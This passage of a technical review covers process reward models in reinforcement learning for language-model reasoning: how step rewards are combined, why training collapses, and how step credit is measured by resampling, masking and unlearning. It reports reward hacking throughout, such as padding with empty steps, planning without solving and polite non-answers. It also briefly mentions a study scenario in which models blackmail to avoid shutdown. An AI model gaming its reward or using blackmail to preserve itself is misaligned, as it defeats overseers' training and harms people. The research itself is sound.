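Tiwari and colleagues' training runs are an extreme case, because the policy was small and the problems were so hard that it solved almost none of them. An outcome reward would also have given it very little to learn from. The runs show that PRM scores can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but they don't show that the PRM prevented training from working. A policy that solved a third of its problems would at least produce some good solutions for the PRM to prefer.

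Drift also occurs with larger policies and easier problems. Rahman and colleagues saw all their forms of drift in a 7-billion-parameter policy with problems of mixed difficulty. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures in three policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters: responses that discuss the problem without solving it, responses with a single step, and responses with no steps at all. In one of the paper's examples, a solution has three steps of general planning, then six steps of mathematics that include errors. Training on the sum of the PRM's rewards made the planning more likely and the faulty mathematics less likely. Repeated over many solutions, this teaches the policy to plan and then stop, even though it seems reasonable for a single solution.

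How quickly the drift appears depends partly on the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared a PRM trained on human step labels with one trained on the same solutions without those labels, using instead a language model's probabilities that each step was right. Policies quickly learned to exploit the PRM trained on human labels. They exploited the other PRM less often and less severely, and with it a 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended up 4% more accurate than one trained on checked answers. One comparison can't establish that human labels make a PRM easier to exploit, but it suggests that accurate labels alone don't make a PRM a safe reward.

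The missing outcome reward is probably the most important limitation. An answer check gives no reward for an empty opening sentence, so on any problem the policy could sometimes solve, a large enough outcome reward would have made attempting a solution more rewarding than the collapsed behavior in Tiwari and colleagues' second run. Cheng and colleagues found that supplementing the PRM with only 10% checkable rewards reduced the exploitation further and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five test sets. For agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends making the credit for each action depend on whether the whole task succeeds.

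Including an outcome reward doesn't always prevent drift. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with an outcome reward and a process reward for resembling human critiques. Late in training, the responses became extremely long and repetitive, and the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The fix was to have the model that compares the critiques check for repetition first. Like the format rule, this fix depends on someone noticing the exploit.

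## Training instability and the rules that combine step rewards

When a policy starts padding its solutions or stops solving problems, the PRM may be giving bad scores, or the training algorithm may be combining reasonable scores badly. Better scores require new labels or a new model, whereas the rule that combines them can be changed in a few lines of code.

### Sums, minima and changes in value

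Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of solution A scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and gives both steps of solution B a score of 0.7. The table shows how four rules combine these scores, and what happens when each solution gains a harmless extra step with a score of 0.9.

| Rule | A | B | A with the extra step | B with the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
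| Product | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The sum ranks A above B, although the PRM scores one of A's steps as almost certainly wrong. The other three rules rank B higher. The extra step raises the sum and the mean, slightly lowers the product and leaves the minimum unchanged.

Best-of-N selection normally uses the product or the minimum of the step scores, but standard reinforcement learning uses the sum. Each step is credited with its return, which is its own reward plus all the rewards after it. If every score is positive, a step that leads to a long continuation gets more credit than one that finishes the problem. This is the incentive behind step inflation, which *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) counters by withholding reward from the last few correct steps before an error.

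Another option is to reward each step by its change in value, as *Rewarding Progress* does. With v_t for the value after t steps, the rewards telescope, just as the advantages did earlier:

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_T − v_{T−1}) = v_T − v₀.

In the example of adding multiples of 3, the total is 0.60 however often the policy restates the task. Making and correcting a mistake adds only 0.05, the amount by which the value rose, because the wrong addition lowers the total by 0.40 and the recheck raises it by 0.45. If the reward counted only the positive changes, a policy could gain about 0.45 each time it deliberately made an error and corrected it. But a PRM only estimates the values, so a policy can still gain by inflating the last score.

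### Repeated steps, clipping and subtraction

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the effect of summing step rewards in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a reward that combined a check of the final answer, weighted 5, with the sum of a PRM's step scores, weighted 1. They had trained the PRM on hard rollout labels, following *Math-Shepherd*.

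The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97) and ended with steps such as "Step nothing" (0.13). The response had a return of 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, it must have contained more than 140 steps.

The PRM's scores and the rule that sums them both contributed. "Understand pattern" contains no reasoning, so 0.98 is too high if the PRM is supposed to reward useful work. The PRM gave "Step nothing" a low score of 0.13, but under a sum even a poor step adds to the total reward. Thirty-nine such steps add up to 5.07, slightly more than the reward for a right answer.

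Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

r′_k = min(r_k − η, 0).

With η = 0.7, the steps in solution A get 0, 0 and −0.6, while those in solution B get 0 and 0. Extra steps can no longer raise the total step reward, and poor ones lower it. The weakness is that an empty solution also gets zero, the highest possible total, so only the answer check rewards the model for solving the problem.

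The other repair, which they call delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1}.

Each step's process reward is its own score minus the next step's score, which has the opposite sign from a change in value. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which keeps its own score, and the last step, which gets no process reward. The process rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k, so each step gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. The total for the whole solution is the first step's score plus the reward for the answer.

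That bounds the reward a policy can get but leaves some incentive to pad. A filler step scored 0.98 gets more process reward than the final step, which gets none, so the update slightly favours postponing the answer. This incentive evidently stayed small in the experiments.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH test problems when the model always writes its most likely next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
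|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% |
| Answer check and a learned outcome model | 30.6% |
| Answer check and summed PRM scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Answer check and normalised PRM scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Answer check and clipping | 30.3% |
| Answer check and delta | 30.7% |
| Answer check, clipping and delta | 31.4% |

Training stayed stable with the learned outcome model, which was also an imperfect network but gave only one score per solution, so the policy had no step scores to accumulate. Normalising the PRM's scores only delayed the collapse. Dividing the total by the number of steps can also reward repetition. In tests on artificial solutions, repeating the last sentence enough times raised the average above the original solution's score. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses an average instead of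 a sum when training its PRM, specifically to reduce reward hacking.

The repairs made the PRM safe to use in training, but it improved accuracy only slightly. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the clipped and subtracted scores to the answer check raised MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and one model got slightly worse. When the models sampled their answers at random instead, the average gain was 1.2 points.

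### The minimum rule

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They replace it with the minimum, the rule that already works in best-of-N selection. Let w be the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps. The return credited to step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w.

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, while steps after it get zero. To implement this without changing the rest of the training code, they multiply each reward by a weight,

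exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T),

and add up the results as usual. A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For solution A at T = 0.1, the score of 0.1 gets 99.9% of the weight, and the total is 0.10.

The PRM, trained on PRM800K, gives wrong steps negative scores. In the solution with three planning steps and six steps of faulty mathematics, summation assigns +2.54 to the first planning step and −1.07 to the first wrong step. The weighted version at T = 1 assigns them −0.14 and −0.32, so training makes both steps less likely, the wrong step more so.

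The experiments compared the two rules with the same PRM, policy and problems. Under summation, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward also included some answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Under the minimum rule, training remained stable for at least 200 steps. The PRM's scores were good enough to train on for that long, so the early collapse came from summing them.

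The next table shows average accuracy under the minimum rule. The runs with answer checks alone used the known answers to all of the roughly 8,000 training problems, while the combined runs used the answers to only about 800.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
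| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Runs with the PRM also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The combination did best for all three policies, which is the best evidence here for using step scores alongside outcomes. The 53.3% needs some caution because most of its five-point lead over the answer check comes from one small competition set, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5% against 60.0%. That would be 33 and 24 correct answers out of 40. The 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-7B is more evenly spread over the test sets.

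The figures also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later. Every run with the PRM as the only reward ended in reward hacking. For the model that reached 49.3%, this began at step 270, when answer accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising.

Cheng and colleagues trace the three kinds of hacking they observed to different causes:

- Planning without solving came from summation.
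- Putting everything into a single step came from subtracting the average step reward at every step, as in Rahman and colleagues' runs.
- Replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", with no solution at all, came from the scores. The PRM reads from left to right and gives a polite sentence a high score without knowing that nothing follows.

The minimum rule can't prevent the last of these and may encourage it, because leaving out the worst step can raise the minimum, while adding a step never does. A response that consists of one harmless sentence scored at 0.9 beats solution B, whose two steps each score 0.7 and may solve the problem.

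Other rubric-based and PRM-based methods are similarly sensitive to the formula. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores each step against a list of criteria and normalises the scores across attempts. When the researchers removed only the normalisation, criteria that every attempt met still earned large positive advantages. The policy wrote more than 4,000 tokens in "Step 1" and never started a second step. Average accuracy on six test sets was 56.8%, compared with 72.5% with normalisation.

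Training can also be stable even when step credit is inaccurate. Suppose the PRM scores the wrong addition in the multiples-of-3 example at −0.5 and the other five steps at 0.9. The minimum rule then gives −0.5 to each of the first four steps and zero to the last two. The step that factors the sum raised the chance of success by 0.45, but it gets the same −0.5 as the mistake that follows it, and the recheck that repaired the mistake gets zero. The outcome reward may compensate at the level of the whole solution, but the step credit is no closer to causal contribution than the PRM's original scores.

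### How much weight step rewards can bear

Training collapsed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, even with the minimum rule and some answer checks. The run was stable until about step 360. The policy then produced a few long, highly repetitive responses that the answer check accepted, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward helped little, because the policy produced forms of repetition that the detector missed. The immediate trigger was a weakness in the outcome reward, which the PRM could not correct because its training data contained no such repetitive text.

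In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) varied the weight of step credit more directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about simulated videos of colliding objects. Each reasoning step had to cite a stretch of the video and a region of the frame. The process reward depended on whether the steps cited the right regions, matched a reference solution and were needed for the answer. Some runs gave this reward to the solution as a whole, and others spread it over the tokens of each step.

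| Training | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example solutions only | 1 | 0.851 |
| Then GRPO with outcome and format rewards | 3 | 0.870 |
| The same, with process rewards for the whole solution | 2 | 0.867 |
| The same, with step credit at weight 0.3 | 1 | 0.867 |
| The same, with step credit at weight 1.0 | 1 | 0.842 |

At full weight, step credit increased the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model tenfold. This divergence measures how much the probabilities that two models give to the same text differ. Updates stayed at the maximum size the algorithm allowed, the training reward fell, and the model ended up less accurate than before reinforcement learning. Training was stable at a weight of 0.3.

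The study used two or three random seeds for its main comparisons but only one for each step-credit setting, so an unlucky run could partly explain the collapse. No version with step credit was more accurate than outcome and format rewards alone, but the researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit with so few runs of 1,000 steps each.

### Bad scores without a sum

Comparing minimum and sum shows that a bad rule for combining step rewards can ruin training even when the PRM is usable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) instead kept the training algorithm fixed and changed only the scorer.

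The model's task is to explain the decisions of a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's request. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, which can combine in 124,416 ways. That is few enough for another program to list every minimal set of features that fixes a given decision. The exact reward compares the features the model names with these sets and penalises both missing and irrelevant ones. It therefore measures whether the cited features determined the decision.

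A 4-billion-parameter model began with a true score of 0.731. After 150 updates with the exact reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The researchers then used a common substitute that measures only whether the named features are sufficient for the decision. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so this scorer can't detect unnecessary ones. The model learned to name seven or eight features when three might be enough. The substitute's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

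Each explanation received a single bounded score, so the model had no step rewards to accumulate. The reward was still easy to hack because the scorer overrated one kind of answer. In repeated tests with other models and settings, this scorer did damage in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the damage varied a good deal, and the task is much narrower than open-ended reasoning, so the result is better evidence that bad scores can cause hacking than of how much harm to expect.

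Scores that were too high did more damage than random errors of comparable effect, and errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no damage. Rewarding only the right decision also failed, but because nearly every attempt got full marks from the start, which left 137 of the 150 updates with no learning signal. The true score ended at 0.714.

Either summing step rewards or errors in the PRM can therefore destabilize training on its own. In the PRM experiments, summation explains the fastest collapses, which happen within tens of updates, and the PRM's errors explain the reward hacking that appears later under a better rule for combining step rewards.

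### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes in value is a form of potential-based shaping, on which Zhang and colleagues based their conditional reward model. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward, where s′ is the state after the step. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards and is usually 1 for written solutions. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential can be any function of the state, so a PRM's score will do.

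With γ = 1, the added rewards sum to the final potential minus the starting potential. All attempts at a problem start from the same potential but can end at different ones, so in tasks of finite length the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of every attempt, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Shaping then adds −Φ(start) to every attempt, whether it is short, padded, right or wrong, so only the original reward can make their totals differ.

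The advantages in the multiples-of-3 example are a case of this. If Φ is the value, the first five steps earn the changes in value given earlier. The last step earns the outcome reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of 0 − 0.95, for a total of 0.05. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the true value as an ideal potential but does not assume it is available. Under the theorem, a poor estimate of it can slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

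A potential that stays positive at the end of an attempt violates the condition on finished attempts. If the potential is a score of this kind, the shaping rewards add up to the score of the final response, which amounts to adding a learned reward for the whole answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) computes the rewards this way. Padding still can't accumulate reward, because the intermediate terms cancel, but the general theorem no longer rules out a policy that exploits the final score.

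Common training algorithms also depart from the theorem's assumptions. *TACO* (2026) rewards language-model agents for tool calls based on changes in success. Because it applies these changes to whole attempts and then normalises within a group, it claims only that the form of the reward is sound. Updating the PRM during training is another complication. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes with the policy, whereas *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that the guarantee still holds. Both claims can be true if the same version of the potential scores the whole of each attempt, because the intermediate terms still cancel.

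Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to ordinary PRM scores. The simpler of their two methods subtracts the solution's average score from each step's score:

F′_t = F_t − mean(F).

Solution A gets +0.27, +0.27 and −0.53, and solution B gets 0 and 0. Both totals are zero, so the step scores give neither solution an overall advantage, but they still identify A's bad step. The second method compares step rewards with the best attainable total, then lowers them in failed attempts and raises them in successful ones where necessary. Forbes and colleagues prove that both methods leave the optimal policies unchanged.

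They tested this on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects, with each step labeled +1 or −1. For each question, they added each solution's step rewards to its outcome reward and checked which solutions had the highest total. With the original labels, about 30% of the top-scoring solutions were wrong (3.2% of all solutions were top-scoring and wrong, and 7.4% were top-scoring and right). With either of the new methods, the top-scoring solutions were exactly the right ones.

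For the averaging method, that result follows from arithmetic, because the adjusted step rewards always add up to zero and leave only the outcome reward in the total. The experiment does show that raw step rewards can favour wrong answers in a real dataset. But Forbes and colleagues only rescored old solutions without training a model, so the experiment gives no evidence that the adjusted rewards help a policy learn. Training algorithms also tend to credit a step only with the rewards from that step onwards. The average depends on steps that the policy hasn't yet written, so a guarantee about totals may not hold exactly for these algorithms.

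They also report that under Gao and colleagues' delta rule, 13.5% of solutions were wrong but received the top score. That figure probably overstates the danger. Only 0.6% of solutions were correct but outscored by another solution, so most of the 13.5% presumably came from questions with few or no correct solutions in the dataset.

### What shaping cannot correct

Potential-based shaping can't change which policies are optimal, so it also can't correct a flawed outcome reward. An answer check gives a reward of 1 to Uesato and colleagues' face-mask solution, which contains a false sentence, and the same reward to a sound solution. Shaping subtracts the same starting potential from both, so their rewards stay equal even if the PRM identifies the false sentence perfectly. Shaping may affect which kind of solution the policy learns first, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the sound one.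 The same applies to the repetitive responses that passed the answer check before Cheng and colleagues' run collapsed.

Step scores can reliably penalise bad reasoning only if they can change which solutions earn the most reward, but then errors in the scores can change this too. Giving the step scores a small weight seems to offer a compromise. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus half of the lowest step score, with scores between 0 and 1. A sound solution with a lowest score of 0.9 earns 1.45, while a right answer with a lowest score of 0.1 earns 1.05. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.50, so every right answer still outranks every wrong one.

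This ranking of finished solutions doesn't guarantee a good policy. On a hard problem, a policy that makes a serious attempt might succeed 10% of the time and typically have a lowest step score of 0.1. With the step reward weighted at 0.5, its expected reward is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A policy that writes only a polite sentence with a score of 0.9 gets 0.45 every time. Attempting the problem would get a higher reward only if the step reward's weight were below 0.125, and at that weight the step reward would do much less to discourage right answers with bad reasoning.

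## Credit measured by intervening on a step, and what it adds to training

Researchers can measure a step's contribution by changing the step, keeping as much else as possible the same, and observing the effect on the answer, rather than inferring the contribution from the step's text. Rollout-based credit is a mild form of this, because it compares a step with whatever the policy might have written in its place. Stronger interventions replace the step with one that means something different, hide the step, or alter the model so that it is less likely to produce the step.

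### When advantage and necessity disagree

Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression, such as "(True or False) and (not False)", which is true. In its first line, the model works out that "True or False" is true. This line is necessary, because a model that wrote "false" there and carried on would get the whole expression wrong. But if the model gets the line right 99.9% of the time and makes no other mistakes, its chance of success is 0.999 before the line and 1 after writing it correctly, so the line's advantage is only 0.001.

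The disagreement can also be in the opposite direction. In the multiples-of-3 example, factoring the sum had a large advantage even though the policy could reach the answer without it.

Du and colleagues don't regard the near-zero advantage as a flaw, since seeing the line barely changes the estimate of whether this model will succeed. That seems right for ordinary policy-gradient training, because the policy keeps writing the line. The difference between advantage and necessity matters when something else, such as a length penalty, pushes the policy to drop steps. If the policy began to skip the line 20% of the time and failed whenever it did, the line's advantage would rise to 0.20, but only after the failures had begun, whereas measuring necessity would have revealed the risk beforehand.

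A step's advantage is small whenever the policy was unlikely to write anything else, even if writing something else would have greatly lowered the expected reward. The stronger interventions try to measure that drop in reward separately from how likely the policy was to write the step.

### Resampling a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, keep the text before a sentence and have the model write the rest of the solution 100 times. They discard the continuations that open with a sentence similar in meaning to the original, and compare the answers in the others with those in 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. If A is the answer with the original sentence S in place, and A′ is the answer after a different sentence T, the importance of S is

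D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

They applied this to 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten MATH problems that it solves 25 to 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt were more important than calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks calculations highest. Both results make sense because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that moment, but the model would usually have done the calculation anyway.

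In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four and is on course to answer 20, overlooking that the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In its thirteenth sentence, it starts converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. The forced-answer test doesn't detect this sentence's effect, presumably because the model hasn't yet calculated anything.

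Resampling fixes only the text before a step, so the model can reintroduce the removed idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens, which makes an important sentence look dispensable. They therefore count how many resamples it takes before an idea stays away, and compute a stricter measure of importance from continuations in which it never returns. They tested this on a scenario in which models resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary measure, but under the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher than the rest and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

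The stricter measure can bring back the collider bias described earlier, because it selects continuations in which the idea does not reappear, and the idea may not reappear because the model was already heading for a different answer.

The divergence also has no sign, as Du and colleagues point out. If a problem has two possible answers, a sentence that raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90% has an importance of 0.51, and so does a sentence that lowers it from 50% to 10%. A shift from one wrong answer to another also counts, although it doesn't affect success. When the model nearly always writes the same thing, few continuations are left to compare. If 97 of 100 continuations begin with an equivalent sentence, the estimate is based on only the other three. The method is therefore least reliable for sentences that the model writes almost every time, where it would be most useful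 because advantage and necessity can differ most.

*Thought Anchors* uses resampling to explain solutions, but resampling can also be part of training. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model picks the step where a failed attempt went wrong, then is trained on the rewards of several continuations sampled from there. This consistently did better than standard GRPO. It also did better than restarting from random steps, so the choice of step seems to matter as well as the extra sampling.

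### Masking a step

Masking hides a step and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. It takes much less compute than resampling because the model only has to reread the solution. But the later text can reveal what was hidden. If a solution works out that 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 and a later line starts with "36 − 10", masking the sum removes little information because the 10 is still visible. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports that changing a step no longer alters the outcome once the continuation has used it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that interventions on a single step, including deleting it, rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning.

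A solution with a step blanked out is also unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences or sentences copied from other contexts changed the final decision much less than inserting sentences the model might itself have written at that point. The model often ignored the artificial insertions. Such edits can therefore understate how much a step matters. Blank text could instead overstate it, if it disrupts the model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing step.

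Different interventions on the same text give results that agree only loosely. Besides resampling sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The average rank correlation between these effects and the resampling effects was only 0.20.

### Suppressing a step by unlearning

A model may be able to recall a fact even when it is hidden from the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model itself. For each sentence of the model's reasoning, they briefly train a separate copy to make that sentence's content less likely. A second term in the loss keeps the copy's behaviour on other text close to the original's. They then ask the copy to answer without writing any reasoning, so that no later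 text can restore or leak the content.

Across four models and four multiple-choice datasets, unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22 to 71% of cases. The unlearning was fairly specific, since answers to other questions from the same dataset were unchanged at least about 95% of the time. It was also incomplete, since the probability of the unlearned sentence fell by only 19 to 72% on average.

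A changed answer is good evidence that the model relied on the content. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached it another way or the unlearning may have failed. Tutek and colleagues chose questions in ordinary language partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the method may be harder to apply to mathematics. They also asked people to rate how well each step supported the answer, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effects.

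### Training on credit from masking

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, use masking to decide how much each part of a solution should count in training. For a problem x, reasoning r and final answer a, the credit of a span s is

I(s) = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x, r with s masked).

The method uses pattern matching to find up to ten spans per solution, mostly equations and sentences, and replaces each in turn with padding tokens to measure its credit. Training converts the credits within a solution to weights from 0.5 to 4 and multiplies the solution's advantage by these weights. The outcome still determines the advantage's sign, so training reinforces high-credit spans more strongly in correct solutions and penalizes them more strongly in incorrect ones.

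The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after 500 updates, averaged over three runs. The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that gives every token in a solution the same credit.

| Model | Masking credit | Equal credit | Random weights | Inverted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

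The gains over equal credit are 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points before rounding, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant. The controls are stronger evidence that the weights contain some useful information about which spans to reinforce. Random weights were no better overall than equal ones, so uneven weighting doesn't help by itself, and inverted credit did worst for all three models.

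Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the method captures genuine causal structure. However, longer spans tended to get more credit (a correlation of 0.56), and chains of calculation made up 28.3% of the highest-credit spans but 2.5% of the low-credit ones. A rule that gave extra weight to long spans or to equations might work as well without any masking, but the experiments don't test one.

The credits are also oddly large. Masking a span lowered the log-probability of the answer by more than 200 on average, which would divide its probability by about 10⁸⁷. That isn't plausible for an answer of a few digits, and the paper doesn't explain the scale. If every credit were too large by the same factor, training would not be affected, because the weights depend only on how the spans in one solution compare. But if long blocks of padding disrupt the model, the comparison between spans would be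 wrong as well. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that padding never appears in the middle of a text during a model's original training.

The main example from Khandoga and colleagues shows how later text can leak an answer. The task is to work out how many of a buffet's 36 dishes Oliver can eat if he avoids mango. The line that calculates a sixth of 36 gets the highest credit, 806, and the final subtraction, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, gets the lowest, 102. They explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the mango dishes have been counted. But the next line states that Oliver can eat 28 dishes, so the result is still visible when the subtraction is masked.

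The paper calls a span a distractor if masking it makes the answer more likely. Of the 13,737 spans analysed, 481 (3.5%) were distractors, including step headings and repeated information. The paper notes that 76.1% of the distractors came from wrong solutions and suggests that wordy reasoning goes with failure. But 83% of all spans came from wrong solutions, so distractors made up about 3.2% of the spans in wrong solutions and 4.9% in right ones, the opposite of what the paper suggests. The formula uses the answer the solution gave, so a distractor in a wrong solution is text that made the wrong answer less likely, and it may be the best part of that solution.

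Assigning credit by masking spans brought no consistent benefit on a set of programming problems. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because a program works only if many parts are right at once, so no single span is decisive, and because their pattern matching is geared to arithmetic. The method also lengthened training by 32 to 74%, although it reached the baseline's final accuracy in fewer than half as many updates.

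### Interventional step credit

Li and colleagues use unlearning instead of masking. They interrupt the model just before step n, when it has read only the problem and the earlier steps h_n, and make it give an answer a_n. They then unlearn step n and measure how the model's confidence in that same answer changes:

c_n = | ℓ_before(a_n | h_n) − ℓ_after(a_n | h_n) |.

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, measured before and after unlearning. Both times, step n is left out of the text and nothing comes after h_n, so later text can't compensate for the change or reveal the step's content. Unlearning a step could still damage the model more generally, so the researchers tested the altered models on 25 unrelated problems. Accuracy was similar whether the unlearned step had high or low credit.

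Because the credit is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a step helps or harms. In the multiples-of-3 example, suppose the model gives 63 with probability 0.4 when interrupted after the factoring. If unlearning the wrong addition raises this to 0.8, the mistake gets a credit of 0.69. A useful step whose unlearning lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.2 would get the same credit. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by computing credits only for solutions that end in the right answer, but such solutions can contain mistakes that a later step repairs. Tutek and colleagues kept the sign in their measure and found steps whose unlearning made the original answer more likely. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened with their measure.

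A step that corrects an error may also get too little credit. Just before the recheck, the interrupted model would probably answer 60, which is 3 × 20. Unlearning the recheck changes its confidence in 60 only if the model was already inclined to check the addition. The method measures how much the model's current guess depends on what it is about to write, but a correction is valuable because it changes that guess.

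The pruning test checks whether a model can still answer correctly without low-credit steps. The researchers took 50 correct solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, deleted a growing share of the lowest-scoring steps, and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy stayed higher when steps were scored by interventional credit than by attention or the model's uncertainty, especially when most of the steps were gone. Because the test removes steps, it gives direct evidence about whether they are necessary. However, the sample is small, and some of the remaining steps may have contained the answer. The test always hid the final step that states the answer, but reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and reach it again.

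### How much of the gain comes from the credit

Unlearning every step during training would be far too slow. Li and colleagues instead computed credits for the steps in 1,000 solutions, labelled the top 40% as high-credit, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the label from the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. They then used its predictions to guide reinforcement learning of two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

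A wrong answer earns nothing in this training, and a right answer earns

1 − 0.15 · σ(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the solution is longer than the average right solution in its group, and σ is the logistic function. In a group of just two right solutions, the longer one has z = 1 and earns 0.89, while the shorter has z = −1 and earns 0.96. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average of the others, so every step gets −0.07 in the longer solution and +0.07 in the shorter. The longer solution is right, but training makes all of its steps less likely, including the ones it needed.

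With step labels, low-credit steps in correct solutions get only part of a positive advantage (half, for the larger model), and high-credit steps never get a negative one. In the example, a high-credit step gets 0 in the longer solution and +0.07 in the shorter, while a low-credit step gets −0.07 and +0.035. The pressure to shorten solutions therefore falls on the steps that seem dispensable.

Li and colleagues report that, compared with the untrained models, solutions became up to 62% shorter (for the larger model) and accuracy rose by up to 8.4 percentage points (for the smaller). Both figures also include the effects of the length penalty and of ordinary reinforcement learning on right answers, and the paper has no ablation that removes only the step credit. The nearest comparison is with TLMRE, the earlier method that the length penalty comes from. The table shows averages over six mathematical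 test sets.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Length penalty without step credit (TLMRE) | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| Step scores based on attention (AttnPO) | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| Length penalty with interventional credit | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

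TLMRE alone accounts for 7.7 of the 8.4 points for the smaller model and 4.3 of the 4.5 points for the larger. With the larger model, the remaining 0.2-point lead over TLMRE depends on one competition, the 2025 AIME, and TLMRE was more accurate on three of the six test sets. So there is little evidence that interventional credit improves accuracy.

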